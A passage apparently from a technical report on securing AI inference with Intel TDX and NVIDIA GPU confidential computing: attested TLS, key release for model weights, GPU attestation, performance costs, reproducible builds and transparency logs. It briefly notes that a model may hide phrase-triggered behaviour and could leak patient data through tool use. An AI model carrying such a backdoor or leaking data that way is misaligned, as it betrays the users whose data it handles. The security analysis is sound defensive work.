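In April, Sardar knew of no attacks on this approach, but work on a formal proof was still under way (*Guidelines for Security Considerations of RATS*, 2026). The clinic should use the approach where it can, though the absence of known attacks is weaker evidence of security than a proof.

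The main overhead is generating a new quote for every connection. In Flashbots' *Attested TLS Protocol Redesign for Scale and Performance*, generating one TDX quote on Google Cloud took about 39 milliseconds, and two simultaneous requests took almost twice as long. At that rate, a server can produce about 25 quotes a second. Checking a quote took about half a millisecond once the collateral was cached.

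For this reason, Flashbots went back to binding the quote to a certificate when a service opens many connections at once. Its new design runs one TLS connection inside another. The outer connection uses an ordinary certificate, and the inner one uses an attested certificate that the domain renews often. The design drops the client's nonce, so the client cannot tell exactly how old the quote is. The clinic does not need this compromise, because it can keep one connection open all day and spend the 39 milliseconds only once.

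Software support is a bigger obstacle for the clinic, because many web clients offer no way to read the exported value. Flashbots suggests splitting the report data into 32 bytes for a hash of the certificate's public key and 32 for the connection's exported value. Clients that cannot compute the exported value can still check the key.

### Work towards a standard

The IETF's Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (SEAT) working group is addressing this problem. Its charter requires the group to support new evidence for each connection and to involve researchers in formal analysis while it writes the specification. The charter also forbids changes to existing TLS messages, which seems to rule out a fix that Sardar and colleagues proposed. Their fix modifies the server's signature message to reach the second level of binding.

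The charter does not rule out attestation during the handshake. At a meeting in November 2025, the responsible area director said that nothing was excluded at that point, according to the minutes in IETF's *SEAT*. The group published a document on security goals and use cases in July 2026 (Mihalcea, 2026, *Security Goals and Use Cases for Integrating Remote Attestation*), when the competing protocols were still drafts in their authors' names. Sardar helped design the post-handshake proposal and so has a stake in the outcome.

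Suppliers are changing their own protocols. Cocos AI's *Beyond the Identity Crisis* describes a redesign in version 0.9.0 that uses exported keying material to reach the second level. In August 2026, Cocos AI published two more advisories, both rated 9.1. One described a client for AMD machines that could accept evidence with its report data missing, and even a well-designed binding gives no protection if the client doesn't check it.

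### TLSLatch

Both remedies described so far require changes to applications or TLS software. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents TLSLatch, a pair of small programs that add attestation to existing software from outside.

The program on the server runs inside the confidential virtual machine and watches for the *g*ʸ that the server sends in each handshake. It confirms that the value came from an active connection on that machine, then requests a quote with this report data:

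*H*(server role, type of key exchange, *g*ʸ)

The program on the client lets the first handshake message through but holds back everything the client sends after that. It computes the same hash from the *g*ʸ that the client received, compares it with the quote and releases the held messages only if they match. The connection then runs at normal speed without further intervention.

None of the seven bindings in the earlier analysis included *g*ʸ. Suppose the operator has stolen the certificate's private key and tries the relay attack. If it sends its own *g*ᵃ, the hash does not match. If it forwards the domain's real *g*ʸ, the hash matches, but the operator cannot compute the encryption keys because it doesn't know *y*.

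The Internet-Draft by Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues says that evidence must include a shared secret to prevent relays. TLSLatch uses only public values, so the two groups appear to disagree. Gu and colleagues' argument looks sound for a stolen certificate key, but it is a written proof with four assumptions, and a check in ProVerif would make it more convincing. Two of the assumptions are that *y* never leaves the domain and that the kernel, the TLS library and the watching program work correctly, so the measurements need to cover all three programs.

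The researchers tested TLSLatch on a server with Hygon CSV, a Chinese technology similar to TDX. Small requests took 2.9 to 5.8 milliseconds longer than with plain TLS.

| Client | Time for a 1 KB request with TLSLatch | Added time for a 64 MB transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Linux | 6.1 ms | 4.6% |
| Windows | 13.0 ms | 1.7% |
| macOS | 10.5 ms | 0.4% |

Generating the evidence took 3.4 milliseconds on the Hygon machine, less than a tenth of what Flashbots measured for TDX. On Google's TDX servers, TLSLatch would therefore probably add about 40 milliseconds to each new connection. With 64 simultaneous requests, the Hygon server handled 271 a second, compared with about 3,100 for plain TLS.

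A batch mode recovers most of that speed by checking many connections together every five seconds. The clinic should not use it, because its notes could reach the wrong machine before the check finishes.

TLSLatch also requires the clinic's TLS connection to end inside the trust domain. Many web services decrypt traffic earlier, at a gateway that distributes requests among servers. If the AI company used such a gateway outside the domain, the clinic would have to encrypt its notes a second time so that only the domain could decrypt them.

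### Releasing the key to the weights

The AI company keeps its weights encrypted on the operator's disks and must get the decryption key to the right trust domain without showing it to the operator. It can automate this with a key service, a program that holds the key and a policy on who may receive it. The process, called attestation-gated key release, works as follows:

1. The AI company encrypts the weights and stores the encrypted file with the operator.
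2. It gives the key service the decryption key and a policy, such as a list of approved measurements.
3. A new trust domain starts without any secrets and creates a key pair.
4. The key service sends a nonce. The domain returns a quote with the hash of the nonce and its public key in the report data.
5. The service checks the quote and compares it with the policy.
6. If everything passes, the service encrypts the weights key with the domain's public key and sends it.
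7. The domain decrypts the weights key, then uses it to load the weights into private memory.

The operator can copy the message in step 6 but cannot open it without the domain's private key. If that key leaks, anyone who also has the message can recover the weights key and decrypt the whole model from any copy of the encrypted file. This is worse than a relay attack on the clinic, which exposes the patient notes in one connection.

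The policy also has to identify the right program. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* explains why launch measurements alone could not do this in the company's own system. The company sells a version of Kubernetes, the standard software for managing containers, that runs each server's containers together in one confidential virtual machine. The launch measurements cover the virtual machine but not the containers that start later, so two different containers on the same machine have identical attestations. Without a further check, either container could fetch the other's secrets.

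The company's key service therefore also checks which container image is requesting the key and what settings it is running with. The same image with different settings does not get the key. On a model server, one changed option could make an approved program write the model's weights to disk.

### Who can change the policy

Anyone who can edit the policy can get the key without breaking any encryption. They can write a program that copies the weights, add its measurements to the approved list and start it in a genuine trust domain, and the key service would release the key as designed.

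| Who can change the policy | What they could do | What could limit the risk |
|---|---|---|
| The operator | Approve its own program and take the weights | The AI company runs the key service elsewhere |
| One administrator at the AI company | Approve a program that leaks the weights | The service requires a second person's approval |
| The AI company as a whole | Approve a model server that logs patient notes | The clinic checks the measurements itself |

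The AI company should therefore keep control of the policy. In Confidential AI's design, the model's owner writes the policy and the key service runs in its own confidential virtual machine. The AI company should attest that machine before giving it the key. The company should also find out how the service accepts policy changes, because an administrator's password could otherwise become the easiest way to steal the weights.

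This arrangement protects the AI company but gives the clinic little assurance. A domain that has received the weights key has satisfied the AI company's policy, which may allow a server that records every prompt. The clinic still has to check the quote against its own list of approved releases.

Tightening the policy affects only future requests. If the AI company learns of a flaw in an approved release, it can remove that release from the list, but domains that already have the key keep it in memory. The company can order them to shut down, though a hostile operator could block the order and keep them running. Re-encrypting the weights with a new key would not help if the operator kept the old file and could extract the old key from one of those domains.

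## Extending the protected boundary to the GPU

Once a trust domain has decrypted the AI company's weights, it has to send them to the GPU, followed by every prompt. The GPU also keeps a KV cache, which holds intermediate results for each token it has processed. All of this data has to be unencrypted in the GPU's memory while the GPU computes.

TDX does not protect the GPU's memory. On an ordinary server, the host's administrators can read this memory and change the GPU's control registers over PCIe, the connection between the processor and the GPU. They can also intercept data sent over it. If the AI company attached an ordinary GPU to its trust domain, the clinic's checks on the quote would all succeed, but the operator could still copy every note.

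### NVIDIA's confidential mode

NVIDIA introduced a confidential mode with its Hopper generation of GPUs, which includes the H100, and kept it in the newer Blackwell generation. The mode works only with a confidential virtual machine, such as a trust domain. NVIDIA has published few details, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed the design by intercepting messages between an H100 and its driver and comparing them with NVIDIA's patents. Their server used AMD's SEV-SNP, but the GPU's side of the process should be much the same with TDX. It starts as follows:

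1. The operator switches on confidential mode and resets the GPU, which checks the signatures on its firmware as it boots.
2. The NVIDIA driver inside the trust domain agrees on a shared secret with the GPU, using an industry protocol called SPDM. Both sides derive separate keys from it for each channel and direction, 44 in all on an H100.
3. A firewall in the GPU blocks the host from most control registers and from a protected region that covers most of the GPU's memory.
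4. Software in the domain requests the GPU's attestation report and checks it.
5. If the report passes, the domain marks the GPU as ready and can send it work.

To test the firewall, the researchers read all of the H100's roughly 4.2 million register locations from the host. With confidential mode on, 99.78% returned zero, but 1,042 still returned values. NVIDIA has not documented what most of these registers do, and the researchers urged the company to explain why they need to stay accessible.

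NVIDIA burns a device identity key into each GPU during manufacture. At boot, the GPU derives an attestation key from a built-in secret and measurements of its firmware. The identity key signs a certificate for the attestation key, and the attestation key signs the attestation report. The report contains 64 measurement records and the driver and firmware versions. A verifier follows the certificates to NVIDIA's root, checks with NVIDIA's online service whether any have been revoked, and compares the measurements with NVIDIA's published reference values. The clinic therefore has to trust NVIDIA as well as Intel.

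### Encrypted transfers through shared memory

The GPU cannot read a domain's private memory, so data passes between them through a staging buffer (or bounce buffer) in shared memory. To send a patient note, software in the domain encrypts it and writes it to the buffer. A copy engine in the GPU fetches the encrypted note, checks that nobody has altered it and decrypts it into the protected region. Replies take the reverse route. Both sides count their messages and use the count in the encryption, so the operator cannot replay an old message.

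Sources disagree about whether data is encrypted in GPU memory. Khan, Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, describe the memory as encrypted. Gu, Valdez and colleagues found that it is unencrypted behind the firewall, and Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, agree. The second account is more convincing because the benchmark study did not examine security, and the GPU's nearly unchanged computing speed is more consistent with a firewall than with memory encryption. The firewall blocks the host's software, but NVIDIA's threat model does not cover an attacker who opens the chip package to probe the memory inside.

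The transfers also leak some information. The driver encrypts the contents of its commands to the GPU's control processor but leaves most of their metadata readable. A hostile host could follow the driver's activity and might reorder commands or make the GPU skip or repeat one. The time a transfer takes can reveal its size. These leaks expose metadata rather than prompts or weights, but the researchers could not fully check the path that carries prompts and weights because NVIDIA's CUDA software, much of which is closed source, handles it. They reported their findings to NVIDIA.

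### Admitting a device to the trust domain

A newer standard, the TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP), lets a confidential virtual machine give an approved device direct access to its private memory. Intel's version is called TDX Connect. The process has six main steps:

1. The host assigns the device to the trust domain and contacts the security manager inside the device.
2. A trusted security manager on the processor's side authenticates the device and checks its measurements.
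3. The processor and the device set up hardware encryption on the PCIe link between them.
4. The domain receives the evidence about the device and decides whether to accept it.
5. The TDX module maps the device's memory requests to the domain's private memory. The IOMMU, a hardware unit that checks requests from devices, enforces this mapping.
6. The device reads and writes private memory directly, and a marker in each packet identifies the traffic as trusted.

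This removes the staging buffer, the extra copying and the software encryption. Programmers also no longer have to decide which data to encrypt before it leaves the domain, so they are less likely to miss data that needs encrypting. Khan and colleagues expect that a network card could then exchange data directly with a GPU, which confidential mode currently blocks.

Direct access has the disadvantage of giving the GPU more power over the domain. A GPU that uses a staging buffer receives only what the domain sends it, but with direct access, faulty or malicious GPU firmware could read or corrupt any private memory that the module has mapped for the GPU. That memory might include more than the model and the prompts.

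### What is in service in December 2026

The staging buffer is still the normal route for GPUs. TDISP is at the demonstration stage on Intel servers.

| Configuration | How data reaches the device | Status |
|---|---|---|
| TDX with one H100 on Google Cloud | Staging buffer | In service |
| TDX with H200, B200, B300 or RTX Pro 6000 GPUs | Staging buffer | Working on servers that researchers and suppliers have tested |
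| TDX with a network device on Azure | Direct, through TDISP | Demonstrated in November 2026 |
| NVIDIA Vera processors with Rubin GPUs on Azure | Encrypted hardware links | Technology preview |

Azure's general-purpose and memory-optimised TDX machines, which use fifth-generation Xeon processors, became generally available in February 2026 (Parkhe, 2026, *Announcing general availability of Azure Intel® TDX confidential VMs*). TDX Connect needs hardware that Intel provides in Xeon 6 processors with performance cores, so a software update cannot add it to those Azure machines.

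On 18 November 2026, Microsoft demonstrated TDISP on a Xeon 6 server, with up to 400 gigabits per second of network bandwidth. The device was Azure Boost, which is not a GPU but handles networking and storage. This is good evidence that direct access works with TDX, but the clinic could not yet use direct access to protect a model on an NVIDIA GPU.

GPU support has taken longer than Intel expected. In 2025, Intel thought operating system support would probably arrive later that year and noted that NVIDIA planned to support direct access on Blackwell. Linux gained its first support for encrypted PCIe links and device authentication only in February 2026. The release notes for version 590 of NVIDIA's driver list only staging buffers for Hopper and Blackwell, and Khan and colleagues found that the necessary support had not yet shipped for their newer B200 system. Intel updated its TDX Connect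 interface specification as recently as September.

Next-generation systems may still use bounce buffers. StorageReview's *NVIDIA DGX Rubin NVL8 Supports Intel Xeon 6 as Host CPU Option* lists an encrypted bounce buffer among the system's features.

Azure's Rubin preview uses NVIDIA's own CPUs, so it does not use TDX. According to Microsoft's *Confidential AI at rack scale* (2026), the customer controls a whole physical machine, including its host operating system. That operating system is part of the trusted computing base, whereas TDX treats the host as hostile.

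### Composite attestation

The clinic now has two devices to check, each with its own manufacturer, certificates and measurements. Composite attestation combines evidence from several components and establishes that they are working together as one system, which separate valid reports do not establish.

Suppose the operator has two H100s, A and B, and only A is in confidential mode. The operator attaches B to a trust domain running the AI company's approved release. When the clinic sends a nonce, the domain returns a genuine quote, and the operator gets a genuine report from A with the same nonce. The quote and the report are both recent and validly signed, and all the measurements match. But the patient notes go to B, where the operator can read them.

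This substitution succeeds only if the software in the trust domain uses a GPU without checking it. But the clinic cannot rule out the substitution from the two signatures, because the quote does not identify a GPU and the GPU's report does not identify a trust domain. Researchers with physical access to a server have shown that a borrowed GPU report can be misused.

To bind the reports together, the software in the domain can take these steps:

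1. It sets up the encrypted session with the GPU and checks the device's identity certificate.
2. It requests a GPU report containing the clinic's nonce and checks that the report comes from the same device as the session.
3. It puts a hash of the GPU report into its own report data, together with the value that ties the quote to the clinic's connection:

report data = *H*(connection value ‖ nonce ‖ hash of GPU report)

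The clinic checks both reports and recomputes this hash. If the operator presents A's report while the domain is connected to B, step 2 fails and the domain sends no notes to the GPU. The clinic still relies on the domain's software to carry out step 2, since a malicious program could hash any report it was given. Whoever reviews the AI company's release should therefore read the GPU checks as closely as the code that handles prompts.

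NVIDIA runs a verification service that accepts the GPU's report and the processor's measurements in one signed bundle, according to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*. The clinic should ask how the service confirms that both parts came from the same machine. If the clinic uses this service, it also relies on NVIDIA to evaluate evidence about NVIDIA's own GPU.

TDISP should make binding easier because the processor authenticates the device before giving it access to the domain. In Microsoft's demonstration, the system also tied the device's configuration and access rules to the virtual machine's launch measurement.

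### Links between GPUs

If a large model doesn't fit in one GPU's memory, the AI company may have to split it across several. The GPUs then exchange intermediate results over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs, and through switches that the operator's software configures. Those results come from the patient notes, so the links need protection too.

On Hopper, NVIDIA's multi-GPU mode encrypts PCIe traffic but leaves NVLink traffic unencrypted for speed. It protects the NVLink connections by giving one customer the whole group of connected GPUs. Someone who could tap those connections would still see unencrypted data.

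Blackwell adds NVLink encryption for up to eight GPUs. On a B300 server, the operator can divide the GPUs into groups of one, two, four or eight and assign the groups to different customers. Yin and Wang ran confidential workloads for separate customers side by side and measured 510 GB/s between two GPUs in the same trust domain.

They also found that a customer can attest the trust domain and each GPU, but not the host program that manages the switches or the routes it has set. Encryption should keep a misdirected message unreadable, but the clinic cannot verify the layout of the connections itself. A composite check on an eight-GPU server therefore needs eight GPU reports and still does not cover the host program or its routes.

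### The cost for inference

Published measurements of confidential GPU inference range from almost no loss of speed to a loss of more than a third. The table shows how much less text TDX systems generated per second with protection on. Where several requests ran at once, their number is roughly the batch size, the number of requests the GPU processes together. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) reports the Google Cloud tests.

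| Study | GPU | Model | Load | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 1 H100 | Mistral-7B | 10 requests per second | 15% |
| Wang and colleagues | 1 H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 5 requests per second | 17% |
| Khan and colleagues | 1 B200 | Qwen3-8B, standard software | 64 requests at once | 39% |
| Khan and colleagues | 1 B200 | Qwen2.5-72B, adapted software | 1–32 requests at once | Under 1% |
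| Khan and colleagues | 4 B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, adapted software | 32 requests at once | 1.5% |
| Khan and colleagues | 8 B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, adapted software | 32 requests at once | About 3% |
| NVIDIA | B300 | Qwen3.5-397B, adapted software | 4–256 requests at once | 1.0–7.5% |
| Yin and Wang | B300 | Several | Various | 13–27% |

Wang and colleagues report losses of 17.7% and 21.1%, which they calculate as a percentage of the slower, protected speed. The table gives these losses as a percentage of the ordinary speed, so they can be compared with the other figures.

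Confidential mode slows the movement of data to the GPU but barely affects the GPU's arithmetic. In Yin and Wang's tests, data moved from the processor to the GPU at 11 GB/s instead of 55 GB/s, while a B300 multiplied matrices at 99.8% of its normal speed. The slower transfer matters a great deal when a server loads a model. GPT-OSS-120B took 287 seconds to load with the standard loader and 8.4 seconds with one that used several encrypted channels at once. In *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025) likewise found that confidential mode slowed a service that repeatedly swapped models in and out of the GPU.

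Once the weights are in place, the number of transfers and commands matters more than their size. Khan and colleagues measured an extra 12 microseconds for each command that the processor sent to a B200. In a test of Qwen3.5-9B with eight requests at once, the server sent about 185 commands for each step of text generation:

185 × 12 microseconds ≈ 2.2 milliseconds

The measured step slowed from 4.51 to 6.79 milliseconds, and throughput fell by a third. A larger batch spreads the added delay over more requests. Developers can also avoid most of the delay by recording a sequence of GPU operations and starting it with one command.

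Reading each new token back from the GPU causes a further loss. Serving software normally does this while the GPU works on the next step, but in confidential mode it has to wait for the transfer. The adapted software in the table moves the wait to a separate worker so that the GPU can continue with the next step.

Differences in software probably explain most of the gap between the two B300 studies. Yin and Wang recovered 57% of the loss in one set of tests by changing one setting, though they caution that their main figures come from single runs. NVIDIA used software with the relevant fixes and advertises up to 98% of normal performance, but only two of its 14 throughput results reach that level. Tinfoil (2026), which sells confidential AI services, found a similar spread on Blackwell. The delay between tokens rose by about 1% with adapted software and about 30% without it, and it more than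 doubled when there were few requests.

Encrypting the traffic between GPUs causes a performance loss that better software cannot remove. The GPUs exchange most of this data while they process the prompt, so the loss is greatest for short replies to long prompts. In Khan and colleagues' eight-GPU test with 1,024-token prompts, the loss was 14.4% for replies of 256 tokens and 1.1% for replies of 2,048. The clinic sends long notes and wants short summaries, which puts it near the high end of that range. If the model fits on one GPU, the AI company can avoid this loss entirely.

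## Linking a measurement to source code: builds, signatures and public logs

A matching measurement shows only that the server runs a program on the AI company's release list. The clinic also needs to know which source code produced that program, and nobody can recover the code from a hash. A talk at FOSDEM (2024), a conference for open-source developers, pointed out that if users cannot rebuild the software, any vendor they trust can attack them by supplying the reference value of a malicious program.

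Connecting the hash to code that people can read takes a chain of records. Each link stops one kind of attack and leaves another.

| Link | Attack it stops | Attack it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed source code | A harmful change that a reader recognises | Someone builds the program from different code |
| Reproducible or attested build | A build server inserts code of its own | The source or a dependency is itself harmful |
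| Signed provenance | An outsider lies about where a program came from | Someone takes over the real release process |
| Signed reference value | The operator supplies its own "expected" hash | The AI company signs a harmful release |
| Transparency log | The AI company signs a secret release for one customer | A harmful release is public, but nobody examines it |
| Comparison with the quote | The operator runs different software | The approved software has a flaw |

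### Source code that every party can read

Pattern Labs and Anthropic argue that everyone whose secrets enter the protected program must be able to audit its source code. If the model owner and the operator share the code only with each other instead of opening it to everyone, the clinic and any reviewer it hires cannot check whether the code stores or forwards notes.

Publishing the server's code need not expose the model, because the program can be a general-purpose loader that receives the encrypted weights later.

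A review covers only the code the reviewer saw. In 2020, attackers broke into the build server of SolarWinds, a maker of network management software, and inserted a backdoor by replacing a source file during the build. The code in the company's repository never changed, so reading it would not have revealed the backdoor (Hugenroth, Lins et al., 2025, *Attestable builds*).

For the same reason, Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn against letting one party control the build. If the AI company builds the server alone, the clinic cannot rule out added code that reveals its notes. If the operator builds it, the AI company has the same worry about its weights.

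### Reproducible builds

A build is reproducible if the same source code, tools and instructions always produce the same output, bit for bit. The AI company can then publish its source code so that anyone can rebuild the program and check that the hashes match. For a trusted execution environment, every stage of the build must be reproducible, including the compiled program, the container image and the final machine image.

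Ordinary builds rarely meet this standard. Compilers insert the date or the name of the folder they ran in, file systems list files in different orders, and package managers fetch the newest versions. Any of these differences changes the measurement, even if the program behaves the same.

In *They don't care about this*, Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce the measurements of 115 projects that use trusted execution environments. Of these, 88 lacked public source code, a public reference value or both, so the researchers could not make a comparison. Of the other 27, they reproduced seven from public instructions and three more with the developers' help.

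None of the three TDX projects in the sample was reproducible. Secret Network, a blockchain platform, came closest. Its MRTD and one RTMR matched the published release, but the other three RTMRs did not, and the developers did not reply to the researchers' questions. Three projects are too few to show that TDX is worse than its competitors, and the study found no statistically significant link between the technology used and reproducibility.

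The obstacles were mostly mundane. One Microsoft framework produced the right hash only when the researchers built it in a folder with the same name as Microsoft's. Another project's developers had documented Ubuntu 22.04 as the build environment but built the release on Debian 11. Two other projects generated a new certificate during every build, so no two builds could match.

The build tool made a large difference. Nix, Bazel and Yocto fix the exact version of every input. Among the non-academic projects, three of the seven that used one of these tools were reproducible, compared with only three of the 57 with no specified build system.

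Four of the 14 non-academic SEV-SNP projects that Wilde and colleagues studied were reproducible, a higher share than for SGX. This contradicts one developer who told them that confidential virtual machines contain so much software that reproducing them is "virtually impossible". Another developer's team had assigned one employee to the problem for five to six weeks, a reasonable expense for an AI company that sells confidentiality.

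Reproducible builds protect users only if someone independent repeats them. The clinic can leave this to a specialist, but it should ask who does it and whether they check every release.

### Attested builds

An attested build runs inside a trusted execution environment, which signs a statement of the build's inputs and outputs. Users check the signature instead of repeating the build. This works even if the build gives a different result each time, and the source code can stay private.

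Hugenroth and colleagues' system starts a fresh protected machine for each build. A small program inside the machine records the hash of the source code, then runs the build in a sandbox. It records the hash first because build scripts can run arbitrary code, and a malicious script could otherwise change the record of its own source. When the build finishes, the machine attests to its own software, the source hash and the hash of the finished program.

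Building 11 test projects one after another took 1 hour 34 minutes this way, compared with 1 hour 22 minutes on an unprotected machine. A stronger sandbox raised the time to 2 hours 14 minutes. Starting each protected machine added about 42 seconds. The prototype ran on AWS Nitro Enclaves, so its users would have to trust AWS.

Arko and Asad (2026), in *Kettle*, describe a similar system from Confidential AI that runs on TDX and SEV-SNP. It writes the source version, dependencies, tools and output hashes into one document and binds that document to the hardware's signature:

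report data = SHA-256(build document) ‖ nonce

Kettle does not yet run the build in an inner sandbox, so a malicious build script can more easily interfere with the record.

With a reproducible build, the clinic has to trust only whoever repeats the build, and it can choose that party or do the work itself. With an attested build, it has to trust the chip maker and the software of the build machine. That software also needs a reference value, so the same problem arises again. Kettle addresses this by making its own machine image reproducible, so that reviewers have to rebuild one image instead of every customer's program.

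The methods can also be combined. Hugenroth and colleagues suggest running the same reproducible build on protected machines from several chip makers. If all the results match, an attacker would have to compromise every maker's system to produce a false result.

An AI company that refuses to publish its server code could use the scheme in *Attestable Audit* (2026). The build machine signs hashes of the private source code, the private build settings and the finished program. A reviewer bound by a confidentiality agreement could read the source, compute its hash and tell the clinic whether it matches the signed one. The clinic would depend on that reviewer's judgement, since nobody else could repeat the review.

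*Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation* (2026) takes a more experimental approach. It replaces the trusted hardware with a compact mathematical proof that a particular compiler produced the program from particular source code.

### Signed provenance

Provenance is a record of where, when and how someone produced a piece of software. The most common standard is Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), which has three main levels. Level 1 requires a record of how the build happened. Level 2 requires a hosted build service to sign the record, and level 3 requires that service to resist tampering during the build.

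Sigstore, a widely used set of signing tools, puts each signature in a public log together with the program's hash and the signer's certificate. A customer can use it to check who signed a download and whether the file has changed since.

A valid signature shows which service produced the record, but an attacker who controls that service's inputs can get one too. On 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a popular collection of JavaScript tools. According to *TanStack Npm Supply-Chain Attack*, by the security company CybelAngel, the packages came through TanStack's real release process and carried valid SLSA provenance. The signatures correctly identified where the packages came from, but users who treated them as a sign of safety installed the attackers' code.

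### Publishing a reference value

The AI company next has to state which measurements a genuine server should report. Platforms use the registers differently. Phala, a confidential cloud service, records the Linux kernel in RTMR1, while Google records the boot loader there. A hash alone is therefore not enough. A useful entry names the release, the platform and the expected value of each register, and the AI company signs the whole entry.

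The company also has to check that the measured item identifies the program. Phala's RTMR3 includes the hash of a configuration file that lists the containers to run. If that file names a container by a label such as "latest" instead of by its hash, someone can replace the container without changing the measurement.

### Transparency logs

A signed release list does not stop the AI company from showing different lists to different customers. A transparency log is a public record that anyone can compare with the list they were shown. Its operator can add entries but cannot change or remove old ones without leaving evidence.

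Most logs use a Merkle tree, which combines the hashes of all entries into one value called the root. For a log with four entries, whose hashes are *h*₁ to *h*₄, the calculation is:

root = *H*(*H*(*h*₁ ‖ *h*₂) ‖ *H*(*h*₃ ‖ *h*₄))

The log's operator signs the root. To prove that the third entry is in the log, the operator supplies *h*₄ and *H*(*h*₁ ‖ *h*₂). The clinic computes *h*₃ from the entry, combines it with these two values and checks that the result equals the signed root. The supplied hashes are called an inclusion proof, which stays short as the log grows, needing only about 20 hashes for a million entries. A consistency proof shows that a newer root extends an older one without altering the earlier entries.

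A dishonest operator could still keep two logs, one for the clinic and one for everyone else, and each would pass its own checks. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) explains that detecting this takes parties other than the operator. Readers can compare the roots they received, or independent witnesses can track the log's history. The log can also run inside a trusted execution environment that prevents its operator from tampering with it. None of these methods helps with a release that was never logged, so the clinic has to reject any release without an inclusion proof.

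*Why Should I Trust Your Code?* (Delignat-Lavaud, Fournet and colleagues) describes such a log, designed at Microsoft for confidential computing. Before accepting a release, the log can require evidence of a reproducible or attested build, or check that auditors can obtain the source. It then returns a receipt containing the inclusion proof and the signed root. The server can send this receipt to the clinic with its quote, so the clinic does not need to contact the log. The prototype registered 1,550 entries a second, far more than an AI company's releases would need.

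### One release and its update

Suppose the AI company publishes release 2.0 of its inference server:

1. The developers publish the source code, and the clinic's reviewer reads it.
2. The company builds the container image, which has the digest *m*. An independent builder repeats the build and also gets *m*.
3. The build service signs a provenance record that links *m* to the source version, dependencies and tools.
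4. The company signs a release statement containing *m* and the expected values of the other registers.
5. The log records the statement and returns a receipt.
6. The clinic connects and receives the quote, the event log, the statement and the receipt. It finds *m* in the event log, confirms that the log matches RTMR3, and checks the signature, the receipt and its reviewer's approval.

Three weeks later, the developers learn of a flaw in one of the server's libraries and publish release 2.1. The new image has the digest *m′*, so RTMR3 changes from *H*(0 ‖ *m*) to *H*(0 ‖ *m′*). The other registers stay the same because the firmware and the operating system have not changed. The clinic's update policy determines what happens next.

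| The clinic accepts | Effect of the update | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Only *m* | The service stops working for the clinic | Staff delay the update or switch off the check |
| Anything the AI company signs | The service continues | Whoever controls the signing key can approve a program that copies notes |
| Signed releases with a log receipt | The service continues | A harmful release works until someone finds it in the log |
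| Logged releases that its reviewer has approved | The service pauses for the review | The reviewer misses something |

The AI company, perhaps under pressure from a government, could secretly build a version that copies notes and send only the clinic's requests to it. The summaries would look normal, the quote would be genuine and the signature would be valid, so a clinic that accepts anything the company signs would have no way to notice. If the clinic also requires a receipt from the public log, the company has to enter the special version there. An auditor can then see that the entry matches no published source code, and has signed evidence against the company.

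The log makes the attack detectable but does not prevent it, and the notes may already have leaked by the time the auditor finds the entry. Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues accept this because cloud services often change every week and cannot wait for every customer to review an urgent fix. Their argument is persuasive for most services, but the clinic has more reason to wait, since it cannot recall a leaked patient record and its reviewer needs to read only the changes between 2.0 and 2.1.

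The operator could also keep running an old release, 2.0, whose signature and receipt remain valid, and exploit the flaw that 2.1 fixed. Release statements can carry an expiry date, or the log can issue a new receipt each day confirming that a release is still the latest. With daily receipts, the clinic would learn within a day that 2.0 was out of date. It might accept both versions for 48 hours, while the company replaces its servers, before rejecting 2.0.

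The AI company also has to remove 2.0 from its key service's policy. Otherwise, an attacker could start the old release, exploit the flaw and take the key to the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this a "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" attack.

### Parts that users usually cannot rebuild

Even if the AI company makes its own software fully reproducible, the server contains parts from other suppliers.

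| Part | Where its hash appears | Obstacle to rebuilding it |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual firmware | MRTD | The operator often supplies it and may not publish the source |
| TDX module | MRSEAM | The source is public, but a rebuild needs Intel's exact tools and settings |
| GPU firmware | The GPU's attestation report | NVIDIA distributes it only as a finished program |
| Model weights | Nowhere, unless the server hashes them | They are secret and come from training, not from a compiler |

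The virtual firmware is the most troubling of these parts because the operator often supplies it, and malicious firmware could record false measurements for everything that loads after it. Thijsman and colleagues cite policy recommendations that treat open-source firmware as a precondition for independent checks. An AI company that can choose its operator should prefer one that publishes the firmware's source and build instructions.

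Publishing source code is not enough. *Confidential Computing Transparency* argues that users also need ways to hold the people who write and review the code accountable. Public logs can help with components that outsiders cannot rebuild. If Intel and NVIDIA logged the hash of every firmware release, neither could secretly give one data centre a special version, but the clinic would still have to trust their account of what the ordinary version does.

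### Signing a model

A general-purpose loader can run many models, so a quote may identify the server software exactly without identifying the model it is running. For the quote to identify the model too, the measured software has to hash the weights before loading them. It can then record the hash in RTMR3 or compare it with a value in its own measured settings.

Model signing works like software signing. The AI company hashes the weights file and signs the hash, and the server loads only files with a valid signature. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) describes a joint project with Tinfoil that packages the weights as a signed and encrypted container image. The signature prevents the operator from substituting a damaged or cheaper model.

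A matching weights hash shows that the server loaded exactly the same file that someone tested or approved. It does not show what data the AI company trained the model on, how accurate the model is, or whether a certain phrase triggers hidden behaviour. Nobody can read the model's billions of numbers line by line, as a reviewer can with source code. The hash also does not cover the instructions that the server adds to each prompt, which can greatly change the answers.

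Compressing the weights to save memory produces a different hash, even if the model's answers barely change, so a published test score applies only to the version the company tested.

The server's code matters more than the weights for keeping the notes secret, because weights stored in a format that holds only numbers cannot open a network connection. The weights become a greater concern if the server lets the model use tools such as web search, because a manipulated model could then put a patient's details into a search query. The clinic's reviewer should therefore check which tools the server offers.

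### Harmful changes, bad dependencies and unread logs

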